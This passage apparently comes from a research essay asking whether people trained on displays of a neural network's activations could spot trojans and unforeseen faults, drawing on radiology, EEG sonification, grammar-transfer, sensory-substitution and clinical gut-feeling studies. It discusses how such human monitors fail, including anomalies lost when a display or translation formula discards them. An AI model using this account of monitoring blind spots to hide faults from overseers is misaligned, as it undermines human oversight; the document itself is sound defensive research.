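The observed difference of 10 milliseconds is 4.7 times as large, so it would arise by luck less than once in 100,000 experiments. Now use a single response to decide whether a suspect is lying. The best rule is to say "liar" whenever the response takes less than 695 milliseconds, and it is right this often:

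Φ(5 / 150) = Φ(0.033) = 51.3%

With four times as many responses, the difference would be 9.4 standard errors, but the rule would still be right 51.3% of the time. The p-value measures the strength of the evidence that there is some difference, which grows with more trials, while the rule's accuracy depends on how much the two groups overlap.

Averaging can make such a weak signal useful. If all 100 people responded to the same suspect and their errors were independent, the average response would vary by only 15 milliseconds, and the rule would be right 63% of the time. But when people share a misleading impression, for example because a suspect has shifty eyes, averaging over more people won't remove it.

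The main mammogram experiments avoid the mistake because the researchers calculated d′ or an AUROC for each reader. Looking only at averages can mislead, as the results from Raat and colleagues' untrained observers show. Their mean ratings of normal images differed significantly from their ratings of the other categories, but their overall d′ was indistinguishable from 0. Some of the difference was in the wrong direction, because they rated future cancer patients' images as more normal than the normal images.

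## Whether trained perception carries over to unfamiliar signals

The radiologists in the mammogram experiments had spent years looking at mammograms, and the novices who picked up some of their skill had also practised on them. Someone monitoring neural networks would have to detect faults nobody has seen before, in models that developers replace every few months. How useful the skill is therefore depends on how well it transfers from one kind of signal to another.

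### Three kinds of transfer

Suppose a listener has learned to recognise one type of trojan in clips made from a network's activations. Three things could then change:

- **New cases.** She hears the same type of trojan in sentences that were not in her training.
- **A new kind of anomaly.** The clips come from the same network and sound as they always have, but the fault is of a type she has never met.
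- **A new display.** The clips come from another network, or a designer has turned the activations into pictures.

People can apply trained perception to new examples of a familiar kind of anomaly. In a study by Raat and colleagues, for example, novices judged mammograms they had not seen during training. Safety depends more on whether people can detect new kinds of anomaly, because training can't cover faults that nobody has thought of.

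Whether a skill extends to a new kind of anomaly depends partly on what the person has learned. For example, a display might show each case as a dot on a two-dimensional plot. Normal dots scatter around the centre with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the anomaly used to train viewers moves a dot 2 units to the right. One viewer might learn to look for dots on the right, while another learns only where normal dots lie and judges each dot by its distance from the centre.

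Now a new anomaly moves the dots by the same 2 units, but at an angle θ to the old direction. The first viewer's sensitivity becomes:

d′ = 2 cos θ

The second viewer's performance doesn't depend on the angle. For a shift of length δ, it is:

AUROC = 1 − ½ exp(−δ²/4)

| Direction of the new shift | AUROC of the viewer who watches the right | AUROC of the viewer who judges distance |
|---|---|---|
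| Same as in training | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 60° away | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 90° away | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Learning what is normal makes viewers somewhat less accurate on the familiar anomaly but helps them detect unfamiliar ones. The loss of accuracy grows with the complexity of the display. If the viewer has to watch 20 independent features instead of two, accuracy on the familiar anomaly falls from 0.82 to about 0.65.

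Hardly any experiments have tested people on a new kind of anomaly in a display they already know. Most of the evidence comes from changes much smaller or much larger than that.

### Learning tied to one place

With practice, people get better at seeing slight differences in the tilt of a line, the contrast of a pattern or the direction of a movement, but even a change as small as moving the signal to another part of the screen can undo this improvement. *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity* describes the classic finding that the improvement applies only to the orientation used in training and to the part of the retina where the image fell. Changing the position tests people on new cases, while changing the orientation is closer to showing them a new kind of anomaly in a familiar display.

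Perceptual learning has two main explanations. Practice might sharpen the responses of neurons in the brain's first visual areas, each of which covers a small part of the scene. Or those neurons might stay the same while a later stage learns which of them to rely on. In the second case, the learner resembles a probe, which also learns a weight for each of a fixed set of inputs and becomes useless if somebody rearranges them.

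Researchers later found that some training schedules make learning less specific, such as practising on several features or in several places. In *High Resolution, High Capacity, Spatial Specificity in Perceptual Learning*, Le Dantec and Seitz (2012) trained people to find targets at 24 locations, then added targets at 12 new ones. People still did significantly better at the trained locations, so varied practice doesn't guarantee that learning will generalize.

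*Within-quadrant position and orientation specificity after extensive orientation discrimination learning* reviews other influences on whether a trained visual skill carries over. Long practice at the limit of what people can see tends to tie the skill to one position. This depends on the difficulty of the training task, not the later one. In one experiment, the skill stopped depending on position when the researchers prevented adaptation, the gradual weakening of the response to a repeated stimulus. In others, the skill largely carried over to a new position if people had already seen the stimulus there during an unrelated task.

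A trainer could apply these results to displays of activations by varying where anomalies appear and by showing people a new layout before they need it. Learning may carry over better than these results suggest if the display is good, because anomalies would then be well above the limit of vision. But if the available cues are weak, viewers would need long practice at that limit, which makes learning specific to what they practiced on.

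### Radiologists and hidden pictures

Radiologists spend their careers searching complicated images, so they might be better than other people at searching any image. Nodine and Krupinski (1998), in *Perceptual skill, radiology expertise, and visual test performance with NINA and WALDO*, had radiologists and laypeople search one of two crowded pictures and recorded where they looked. The hidden targets were Waldo, the children's book character, and the name "Nina", which the caricaturist Al Hirschfeld used to hide in his drawings. Nodine and Kundel (1997), in *Al Hirschfeld's NINA as a prototype search task for studying perceptual error*, had earlier argued that finding the name is comparable to finding an abnormality on an X-ray, because camouflage makes both hard to see.

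The radiologists were not significantly more accurate than the laypeople, and they took longer on average to find the targets. Nodine and Krupinski concluded that radiologists' expertise combines visual and cognitive skills that are specific to their medical training. The test used only two pictures, so it could have missed a real difference in accuracy. Both the display and the target were also new to the radiologists, so the result is little help in predicting how they would do with an unfamiliar disease on a chest X-ray.

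*The Nature of Expertise in Radiology* claims more broadly that expert skills in one field do not transfer to others. It cites Nodine and Krupinski in support, so it isn't fully independent evidence. Simpler abilities may transfer. Sowden, Davies and Roling found in 2000 that radiologists are better than other people at seeing faint contrasts, although people who already have this ability might be more likely to become radiologists.

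Sahraian, Yousem and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Radiology Trainees’ Perception Using Where's Waldo?*, tested transfer in the opposite direction, from general search practice to radiology. Trainee radiologists marked possible abnormalities on 50 chest X-rays. Some of them then studied seven Waldo pictures over three weeks, and everyone repeated the test. Both groups became more accurate, with no significant difference between them, but the Waldo group's working time fell more. General search practice made the trainees faster but no better at recognising abnormalities, though seven pictures is very little practice.

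### A general talent for recognition

Even if training doesn't transfer, some people may be better than others at learning any new kind of image. The psychologist Isabel Gauthier and her colleagues found that people who do well on tests with unfamiliar objects also tend to be better at finding nodules in chest X-rays, even without medical training.

A general recognition test could help select people to look for anomalies in a network display, although this wouldn't be transfer, since nobody would have learned one task and then used the skill on another. Suppose test scores had a correlation of 0.4 with sensitivity to these anomalies, an invented figure because nobody has measured the correlation. The top tenth of test-takers score on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so they would average about 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7 standard deviations above the mean at detecting the anomalies.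 An experiment with a dozen random volunteers could therefore underestimate what selected people can do.

### Grammars in new symbols

Artificial grammars allow a stricter test of whether trained perception carries over to a new display. After people have studied letter strings that follow a set of rules, the experimenter keeps the rules and replaces the letters with other symbols. The string VTTTX might become a row of coloured squares in the order blue, red, red, red, green.

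Altmann, Dienes and Goode (1995) tested whether learning carries over from one sense to another. In four experiments, people studied one kind of material and were tested on another. The pairs were letters and music, or graphic symbols and nonsense syllables. The researchers did not explain how the two kinds of material corresponded. People scored above chance on the new material but always did better with the kind they had studied.

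Dienes and Altmann, in *Transfer of implicit knowledge across domains*, then tested how much of the skill carries over. Their participants watched 18 strings six times each and afterwards judged 58 new ones. In the first experiment, 48 people switched between colours and the written names of those colours, so the correspondence was obvious. In the second, 40 people switched between colours and letters, which have no natural connection. The last column of the table shows how much of the advantage over guessing remained.

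| Materials | Correct, same material | Correct, other material | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and colour names | 67% | 63% | 76% |
| Colours and letters | 74% | 56.5% | 27% |

People kept most of their skill when they already knew how the two displays were related, but lost most of it when they didn't. With a new network, they probably wouldn't know.

The remaining 56.5% corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.33 if people have no bias towards either answer. A person with this sensitivity who wrongly flagged 5% of valid strings would catch only 9% of invalid ones. At 74% correct, they would catch 36%.

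Participants also rated their confidence on a scale from 50 to 100. With familiar material, they were 5.5 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. After the switch, the difference was about one point and not statistically significant. Yet when they believed they were guessing, they were right 60% to 63% of the time. The skill that transferred therefore seems to be largely tacit. A monitor with this skill might raise useful flags but would struggle to tell which ones to trust.

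Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, questioned the evidence for transfer, partly because most experiments had no untrained comparison group. People typically scored 55% to 60% after a change of symbols, but some groups with no training had scored 56% to 60%. Even untrained people may notice that some invalid strings look odd next to the rest of the test. Redington and Chater still thought transfer was probably real.

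Dienes and Altmann's design largely avoids this problem. Half of their participants studied one grammar and half studied another, and all took the same test. Each test string was valid for one group and invalid for the other, so a preference people had without training would cancel out in the average.

The second objection is that people may not be transferring knowledge of the grammar. Redington and Chater showed that a simple program that remembers only pairs and triples of letters, and works out the correspondence during the test, can do much better than people. With one widely used set of strings, it is enough to notice that the first two letters always differ. Someone who rejects every string that breaks this pattern and accepts the rest will be right 58% of the time.

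Tunney and Altmann (1999), in *The Transfer Effect in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found such a shortcut in the 1995 experiments. They reproduced the transfer effect, then found that people had used a single cue to reject some of the invalid strings. Without that cue, people could no longer tell valid strings from invalid ones in the new material. *Statistical Learning Within and Between Modalities* (2006) also found that this kind of learning stays tied to the material people studied.

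Together, these results suggest that people can transfer what they learn about simple patterns, such as an immediate repetition, which are much the same in letters, colours or notes. A viewer might likewise recognise a suspicious repetition in a new display of activations. But a programmer can write a check for repetitions in a few minutes, so human viewers are least needed for this kind of cue.

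### Brain recordings turned into sound

The most encouraging results with a new display come from medicine. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Some seriously ill patients have seizures with no outward signs, which a specialist usually has to find in the wavy lines of an EEG chart. Parvizi, Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting silent seizures by their sound*, cite a mean delay of about three hours for urgent readings at several North American hospitals. They wanted to know whether people with no EEG training could immediately hear a seizure in an EEG converted to sound.

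Their program uses the signal from one pair of electrodes to control the pitch, loudness and tone of a synthetic voice. Without a seizure, the voice is fairly steady. During one, it wavers strongly and rhythmically. The experiment went like this:

1. The researchers chose 84 recordings of 15 seconds each. Three specialists classified 7 as seizures, 25 as seizure-like activity and 52 as neither.
2. Thirty-four medical students and 30 nurses watched a four-minute training video.
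3. They listened to a clip from each side of the brain and answered "seizure", "nonseizure" or "I do not know".
4. A recording counted as a reported seizure if the listener answered "seizure" for either side.

Twelve neurologists and 27 of the students also judged the recordings from the usual charts. The table gives the results for two definitions of a correct answer, with approximate d′ values calculated from the average rates.

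| Judges and display | Seizures only: hits | False alarms | d′ | Seizures and seizure-like: hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, sound | 98% | 34% | 2.5 | 79% | 15% | 1.8 |
| Nurses, sound | 95% | 35% | 2.0 | 77% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Neurologists, chart | 86% | 13% | 2.2 | 88% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Students, chart | 76% | 35% | 1.1 | 62% | 35% | 0.7 |

The paper's abstract combines the best figure from each definition. It gives a sensitivity of 98% for seizures and a specificity of 85% that counts detecting seizure-like activity as correct. The students reported a seizure in about 18 of the 25 seizure-like recordings and in 8 of the 52 others. About one in five of their reports concerned a true seizure. Parvizi and colleagues therefore recommend the method for deciding which patients need a specialist's attention first, and note that even specialists often disagree about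 the seizure-like patterns.

The 98% also comes from only seven recordings. If one in five silent seizures were impossible to hear with this method, a sample of seven would still include none of them 21% of the time. Testing more listeners would not reduce this uncertainty. Parvizi and a co-author also had a financial interest in the result. According to The Hospitalist, they invented the method and cofounded a startup that licensed it.

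The experiment shows that people can use an unfamiliar display of an unfamiliar signal after four minutes of instruction. It doesn't show tacit detection, because they learned from the video to listen for rhythm. They also didn't have to learn a new perceptual skill, since nearly everyone can hear a rhythm. The designers could turn the abnormality into a sound pattern people already recognise because specialists knew what a seizure looks like. Nobody has this knowledge about an unforeseen fault in a neural network.

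Other EEG experiments confirm that much depends on the design of the sound. Listeners in *Rapidly Learned Identification of Epileptic Seizures from Sonified EEG* (Loui, Koplin-Green and colleagues, 2014) could not tell seizures from normal activity at all until after a short training session. In a study of newborn babies, *Clinical implementation of a neonatal seizure detection algorithm*, some seizures made a distinctive high-pitched sound. People who listened for it had the fewest false alarms of any group but missed many seizures that sounded different. An automatic detector had an AUROC of 0.98 on the same examples, which left people little room to improve on its performance.

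*Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care* also describes a trial with 34 intensive-care patients, in which doctors without epilepsy training listened to EEG converted to sound for 30 seconds per side of the brain. They caught 0% of silent seizures by clinical suspicion alone and 100% after listening, and specificity rose from 76% to 85%. The doctors sometimes confused seizures with rhythmic movements or electrical interference. Anyone who listens for a single striking cue is likely to make similar mistakes.

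### Information through the skin

Research on touch offers better evidence about long practice with an unfamiliar display. In sensory substitution, a device conveys information through a sense that doesn't normally carry it. In the 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues seated blind volunteers in a dental chair with a grid of 400 small tips in its back. A camera controlled the tips, which pressed the image into the person's skin. *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* (2023) describes how the volunteers improved over days of training. They learned to tell horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines apart, and more advanced users could distinguish simple objects and even faces.

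People did better when they could point the camera themselves. The review attributes this to active exploration, in which people learn how each of their movements changes what they feel. A display of activations could allow similar exploration by letting viewers edit a sentence and immediately see or hear the effect. No study has compared this kind of exploration with passive viewing for neural networks.

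Newer devices are much smaller. One puts a grid of electrodes on the tongue, and another is a wristband that turns sounds into vibrations for people with hearing loss. In a test of the wristband, users felt one of 14 everyday sounds and chose from three answers, and their scores rose over time. The review lists Neosensory, a company that makes such devices, among its authors' affiliations. Several of the review's more dramatic examples are unpublished or come from a single user.

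All of these devices convey something people can check in other ways. A blind user who senses a ball through a device on the tongue can reach out and touch the ball. But a viewer who senses something odd in a network's activations has no such check unless somebody planted the fault.

In *Metamodal Coupling of Vibrotactile and Auditory Speech Processing Systems* (2023), Damera, Malone and colleagues trained 20 people to recognise words as patterns of vibration. One group learned a code that followed the timing of speech, and the other learned a code that did not. Both codes gave similar words similar patterns. The two groups learned equally well, but brain scans showed that only the code that followed the timing of speech engaged the areas that normally process spoken words.

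People can therefore learn a fairly arbitrary code if they practise on examples with known answers. A code that matches a familiar sense might also let them use abilities they already have, such as recognising a word in an unfamiliar accent, but the brain scans alone don't establish that.

### Sounds made from a network

Port and colleagues came closest to combining these ideas with neural networks, in an experiment where people matched speech-like sounds made from a network's face vectors. The display was new to the participants, who got 67% right after one short demonstration.

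A program did much better with the same sounds, even though it had to choose among many people instead of three. It compared each clip with the average sound for each person in the test collection, and in 99% of cases it picked the person whose average vector was closest to the original vector. The sounds therefore contained nearly all the information needed for the task, and untrained listeners used only part of it. Port and colleagues expect that people would need significant time to learn a practical system, so the listeners' 67% may be far below what people could achieve with training.

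The participants were also tested on whether they could remember the sounds. The experimenter played one of the three reference clips three times, and about 30 seconds later the participants had to say which it was. Nineteen of the 21 were right. Someone monitoring a network would have to remember for days or weeks what normal activity sounds like, which is far more demanding.

Preserving more of the information made the sounds less pleasant and eventually less useful. As the researchers gave more weight to keeping the distances between vectors, the output changed from a single speaker to a noisy chorus and then to plain noise. At the highest setting, the clips were hard to tell apart by ear. A display can therefore be faithful to the activations by a mathematical measure and still make their differences hard to hear.

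Perone, in *Listening to the neural network gradient norms during training*, made the training process itself audible. During training, a program calculates a gradient, which indicates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. The gradient's norm is its overall size. Perone trained a small network with four layers to recognise handwritten digits, and played one short tone per layer after each training step:

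pitch in hertz = 200 + 100 × norm

A norm of 2 gives a tone of 400 hertz, an octave above the lowest possible tone. Each clip covers the first 200 steps and lasts about 12 seconds. The pitch rises gently with a suitable learning rate, but when the rate is far too high, the pitch shoots up and training breaks down.

This is a demonstration, and Perone did not test whether listeners could recognise a failing run. A program could instead compare the same four numbers with a threshold. Sound may be more useful to people who are busy with something else. *Sonification Aesthetics and Listening for Network Situational Awareness* (Vickers, Laing and colleagues, 2014) makes this case for administrators of computer networks, who can't watch a screen all day but could notice a change in the background sound. A blind engineer who commented on Perone's article already listened to training statistics through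 screen-reading software, and thought tones would give him a better intuition for what was happening.

### A "text sense" for language models

A more ambitious proposal appeared in an online discussion of AI research. Its author suggested that people could learn to read a language model's internal vectors directly, and outlined the following steps:

1. Collect high-quality texts and images, and run them through a large model.
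2. Turn the model's vectors into colours, sounds or vibrations. At first these will seem random.
3. Show people many of these patterns next to the original texts.
4. Continue until people can tell what a text is about from the pattern alone.

The main aim was to help people take in information faster. But the author also thought that someone with this "text sense" might get a feel for how the model represents things, which could help with interpretability. Nobody seems to have tried it.

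The experiments with touch make the idea less far-fetched, but they involved much less data. Port and colleagues' face vectors had 128 numbers. One layer of Qwen3-8B produces 4,096 for each token, about ten times the number of tips in Bach-y-Rita's chair (400). A designer would have to discard most of this information, and might discard the anomaly with it.

Learning to read meaning is also different from learning to notice anomalies. Fluent readers often overlook misspellings because they attend to what a text means. Similarly, a person with a good text sense might get the gist of a sentence from its pattern and miss the small deviation caused by a trojan. Training on pairs of texts and patterns rewards people for recovering the text, but the anomalies that matter most are those the text doesn't reveal.

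One commenter objected that a network trained from random starting weights probably represents concepts in its own way. The author replied that one AI can easily use another's internal vectors, and that people can do something similar, at least to some extent. The author's example was a vest that turns a three-dimensional scene into vibrations, which wearers gradually learn to interpret. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that people couldn't learn any network's code, since a learner only needs the code to stay the same, but it doesn't address whether someone who has learned one network's code could then monitor another.

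In the simplified layer of 4,096 activations from the section on theory, a display that captured a quarter of an anomaly's squared length gave a d′ of 5. If the new network arranges its activations in an unrelated way, the display's two viewing directions are no better than random ones, and d′ falls to about 0.22.

A programmer could try to translate between the networks by running both on the same sentences and fitting a formula that converts the new network's vectors into the old one's. The viewer could then keep the familiar display, much as Dienes and Altmann's participants kept most of their skill when they knew which colour each word stood for. But because the formula would be fitted to ordinary sentences, it may remove an anomaly that lies in a direction those sentences hardly use, and the display would then look normal.

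## Records of unexplained concern in hospitals and security screening

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged material that researchers had prepared, and they usually knew that some of it was abnormal. Doctors, nurses and security officers form suspicions during ordinary work, where nearly every case is harmless. A few institutions have recorded these suspicions and compared them with what happened later.

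### Doctors' gut feelings about sick children

Most children who see a family doctor with a fever have a minor infection, but about one in 200 has a serious illness that is easy to miss. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, studied 3,890 acutely ill children in Flanders, Belgium. At the end of each consultation, before any test results arrived, the doctor recorded a clinical impression of whether the child seemed seriously ill, based on the history and examination, and any gut feeling that something was wrong, even if the doctor was unsure why. A panel that didn't know these answers later decided which children had gone to hospital with a serious infection.

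There were 21 such children. The doctors had a gut feeling about 120 children, including 13 of the 21. The other 107 were false alarms, about eight for each correct one, and d′ was about 2.2.

The more interesting children are the 3,369 whose clinical impression was reassuring, because here the gut feeling contradicted the doctor's own examination.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
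| Gut feeling that something was wrong | 2 | 44 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

(2 / 6) / (44 / 3,363) = 25.5

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a flag raises the odds of illness. The odds were 6 to 3,363, or about 1 to 560, before the flag and 1 to 22 after it, so acting on every gut feeling would have meant 22 false alarms for each sick child flagged. This is a strong signal, but it comes from only two flagged children who were sick, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 7.9 to 82.

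Van den Bruel and colleagues also looked for the causes of the gut feelings. Convulsions, drowsiness and abnormal breathing contributed, but the strongest influence from outside the examination was a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones. When a parent had this concern, the odds of a gut feeling were 36 times as high. Parents know how their child normally behaves when ill, so the doctors may partly have been passing on a comparison the parents had made.

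Together, the recorded features explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings. The rest could be tacit knowledge, noise, or cues missing from the researchers' form. More experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings that went beyond their clinical impression, and theirs were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that doctors gradually come to include the triggers of these feelings in their conscious assessment.

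Later studies were less encouraging. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, 518 clinicians in England assessed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. After the researchers allowed for other factors, a gut feeling was not associated with whether the child returned in worse condition. But clinicians prescribed antibiotics more often when they had a gut feeling, and treatment may have prevented some of the deterioration that would have confirmed it. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* found that gut feelings had limited value for predicting serious bacterial infections, especially when they came from trainees, but that a sense of reassurance did predict that a child had no such infection.

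### Gut feelings about cancer

Cancer is a harder test because the outcome can take months to appear. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) combined four studies of general practitioners (GPs). Cancer was found in 199 of the 3,155 patients about whom GPs had a gut feeling, and in 249 of the 14,265 others. The GPs raised about 15 false alarms for each cancer they flagged, and had no gut feeling about more than half of the patients with cancer.

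The review reports the result as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of cancer with and without a gut feeling. In the Norwegian study, for example, 58 of 1,515 flagged patients had cancer, compared with 24 of 3,854 others:

(58 / 1,457) / (24 / 3,830) = 6.35

Across the four studies, the pooled odds ratio was 4.24 (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 7.94), but the individual results varied widely.

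| Patients | Flagged | Cancers among them | False alarms per cancer | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish general practice | 256 | 8 | 31 | 6.2 |
| Norwegian general practice | 1,515 | 58 | 25 | 6.4 |
| Abdominal symptoms, six European countries | 1,097 | 64 | 16 | 4.9 |
| Already on a Danish cancer pathway | 287 | 69 | 3 | 1.9 |

The last study had by far the fewest false alarms per cancer, although the GPs' gut feelings were the least informative there. The GPs had already referred these patients for investigation, so cancer was common even among those who prompted no strong gut feeling (14%). Without this study, the pooled odds ratio rises to 5.43, and the results of the other three studies are similar.

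These figures probably overstate how well a GP's gut feeling predicts cancer, because a gut feeling also leads to more tests. In the Norwegian study, GPs investigated 89.5% of the patients they had a gut feeling about and 30.6% of the others, so they were more likely to miss a cancer in the second group. As an extreme case, suppose cancer was equally common in investigated and uninvestigated patients within each group, and all the cancers in uninvestigated patients stayed undiagnosed. The true odds ratio would then be about 2.2 instead of 6.35. The real bias is likely to be smaller, since GPs presumably tested the patients with more worrying symptoms, and many missed cancers are eventually diagnosed.

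Some of these feelings could be explained. Friedemann Smith and colleagues included studies of cancer suspicion under various names, and one of the most common triggers was unintentional weight loss, which any doctor could name. Other cues are closer to tacit knowledge. One GP described a change in a patient's colour that was not ordinary anaemia but "just a magnolia colour", and said that a doctor has to know the patient to notice it.

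Some GPs leave their gut feelings out of referral letters because specialists have rejected referrals that lacked clinical evidence. This makes gut feelings harder to study, because researchers can't compare an unrecorded suspicion with the patient's outcome.

### Nurses who record their worry

Hospital nurses see the same patients for hours at a time and soon learn whether their concern was justified, which comes close to Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition. Many hospitals already let nurses call for help because of worry alone. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) describes worry as a common criterion in early warning systems, for use when other signs don't indicate that a patient is getting worse.

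Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses in four units of the Mayo Clinic to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4. The nurses gave a score at the start of each shift and updated it whenever their worry changed. A score of 2 or more meant they thought the patient was deteriorating. The scores stayed out of the medical record, and the researchers did not explicitly tell the doctors about them.

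Over 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift), there were 76 transfers to intensive care. The usual risk of such a transfer was 0.15% per patient per day. It was 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4 (likelihood ratio 17.8) and 5.8% after a score of 4 (likelihood ratio 40.4). There were still about 37 false alarms per transfer at the lower threshold and 16 at the higher one. But many patients deteriorate without going to intensive care. Three reviewers who did not know the scores examined 492 episodes in which nurses had suspected deterioration, and confirmed it in 380 (77%).

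The nurses' worry could also help cause the outcome it predicted. When nurses gave a score of 4, they contacted a doctor or other provider 98% of the time, and the hospital's emergency team received a call within 24 hours in 63% of cases. Keeping the score out of the record doesn't remove this influence, because a worried nurse can still call for help. Nurses may also have given some of the highest scores when the patient was already visibly collapsing.

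Romero-Brufau and colleagues had a second nurse rate the patient in 611 patient-shifts to check whether the scores depended on the individual nurse. The two nurses agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. Chance alone could produce nearly this much agreement, because nurses rarely gave a score of 2 or more. Two nurses who each flagged a random 4% of patients would agree 92% of the time.

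The study also couldn't separate intuition from conscious analysis. A nurse who gave a score of 3 may have had a list of reasons, but nurses weren't asked for them.

### The CONCERN trial

Asking nurses for a score adds to their work, and they may hesitate to record a vague feeling. CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), does not ask for a score. It relies on the observation that when nurses are concerned about a patient, they change how they measure the patient, as described in University of Colorado Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients*.

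Suppose a nurse normally records a patient's blood pressure every four hours. One day she records it at 8:00, 12:00, 13:00 and 13:40, and every reading is normal. A program that uses only the readings has no reason to raise an alarm, but the shrinking gaps between them suggest that she is worried. CONCERN works like this:

1. Nurses document their work in the electronic record as usual.
2. A machine-learning model analyses what they record, how often and when.
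3. Every hour, it produces a risk score for each patient.
4. The care team sees the patient's risk level as green, yellow or red.

The nurse doesn't have to give a reason, or even decide that she has a concern worth reporting. Researchers can express her behaviour as a number and compare it with outcomes. The signal is partly explicit, though. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, nurses also write their concerns in comments that colleagues rarely read, and the model can use these too.

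Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) published the plan for a trial in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* and reported the results in 2025. They randomly assigned whole hospital units to two groups, and only care teams in one group received the CONCERN scores. The trial ran for a year at each site and covered 74 units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions.

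In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, according to NEJM Journal Watch, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Liu, in a summary for physicians, reports a 35.6% lower risk of death at any given moment of a hospital stay. The American Medical Informatics Association adds that the average stay was more than half a day shorter and the risk of sepsis 7.5% lower. The trial's planned outcomes also included cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care, which these figures don't cover.

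This is much stronger evidence of practical value than the earlier studies, which could show only that concern and illness went together. Randomisation makes it likely that giving staff the scores reduced deaths, although chance differences between the groups are more likely with 74 randomised units than with 60,000 separately randomised patients. But the trial tested the whole system, including how staff responded to a red label, and wasn't designed to test whether nurses could have explained their concern.

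KMWorld's *Tacit knowledge contributes to better hospital patient outcomes* reports that CONCERN detected deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than models based on physiological measurements. This is relevant to the claim that people can notice an anomaly before automatic methods do. But the nurses had information that the other models lacked, such as a patient's unusual pallor. Someone watching a display of activations would not have this advantage over software.

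### Behaviour detection at US airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried to use human suspicion on a much larger scale. In its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme, officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. By 2012, about 3,000 of these officers worked at 176 airports, and the programme had cost about $900 million since 2007.

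Officers typically had less than 30 seconds to observe each passenger, and gave points for behaviours on a list of dozens. Passengers whose points passed a threshold went through a search and a casual conversation. If the officers became more suspicious or found something like a forged document, they called the police and explained their concern. The officers therefore had to give reasons, unlike the doctors and nurses. But 21 of the 25 officers who spoke to government auditors said that people could interpret some of the behaviours differently.

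The auditors came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) found that TSA had deployed SPOT nationwide without first establishing a scientific basis for identifying suspicious passengers in an airport. TSA also had no measures of whether the programme was achieving its goals.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) examined the evidence that had appeared since, citing reviews of more than 400 studies in which people judged from behaviour whether someone was lying. They were right about 54% of the time. That is a d′ of 0.2 for an unbiased observer facing equal numbers of liars and honest people, about the same as an ideal viewer would achieve looking at one case in a random plane of activations.

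According to SPOT's own records, officers at 49 airports referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening over two years. They passed about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or one for every 167 referrals. The reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. An arrest for drugs shows that a passenger had something to hide, but it is poor evidence that the officers could recognise a terrorist.

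The Department of Homeland Security, which includes TSA, had commissioned a study that seemed much more favourable. It found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the definition. GAO identified several problems with this comparison:

- Officers knew which passengers they had selected at random, and may have searched them less thoroughly.
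- Passengers selected for their behaviour began the search with more points, so they were more likely to reach the threshold for calling the police. Without a call to the police, there could be no arrest.
- Some officers chose "random" passengers by calling out numbers that came to mind.
- The researchers collected 61% of the data on randomly selected passengers in three months, but only 33% of the data on the others.

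Whether SPOT found more high-risk passengers than random selection would was unknown, because nobody had measured how common they were among ordinary travellers. Officers made between 0 and 26 referrals per 160 hours of work. The airport where they worked explained more of this variation than any other factor GAO examined, though TSA pointed out that passengers differ between airports.

GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding until TSA had scientific evidence that it worked. The Department of Homeland Security disagreed and called some of GAO's conclusions misleading, saying that GAO's reanalysis had used different statistical techniques. GAO replied that it had first repeated the original analysis with the same methods.

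TSA later shortened its list to 36 indicators and cited 178 sources in support. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that only three of the sources provided valid evidence for the indicators they were meant to support, and that 28 of the 36 indicators had no valid evidence. Most of the sources were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. The findings show that after a decade TSA still couldn't tell whether its officers could recognise a dangerous passenger.

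### Whether network viewers would resemble nurses or officers

The hospital and airport records differ in how soon the outcome is known, whether someone records the flag before then, and what happens to the cases that nobody flags. The last two rows of the table cover the same points for people watching a network's internals.

| Observers | When the outcome arrives | Record before the outcome | Unflagged cases |
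|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with sick children | Usually during the same illness | Yes | Researchers checked for hospital admissions |
| GPs looking for cancer | Often after months | Yes, in the studies that followed patients forward | GPs investigated fewer of them |
| Nurses | Often within 24 hours | Yes | Nurses kept caring for them |
| Airport officers | In minutes for a forged document, rarely or never for terrorism | Officers flagged first, but added points during the search | Passengers boarded their flights |
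| Viewers, planted faults | Immediately, if the researcher reveals it | Easy to arrange | The researcher knows the answer |
| Viewers, real faults | Unknown, perhaps never | Easy to arrange | Nobody investigates them unless someone takes a sample |

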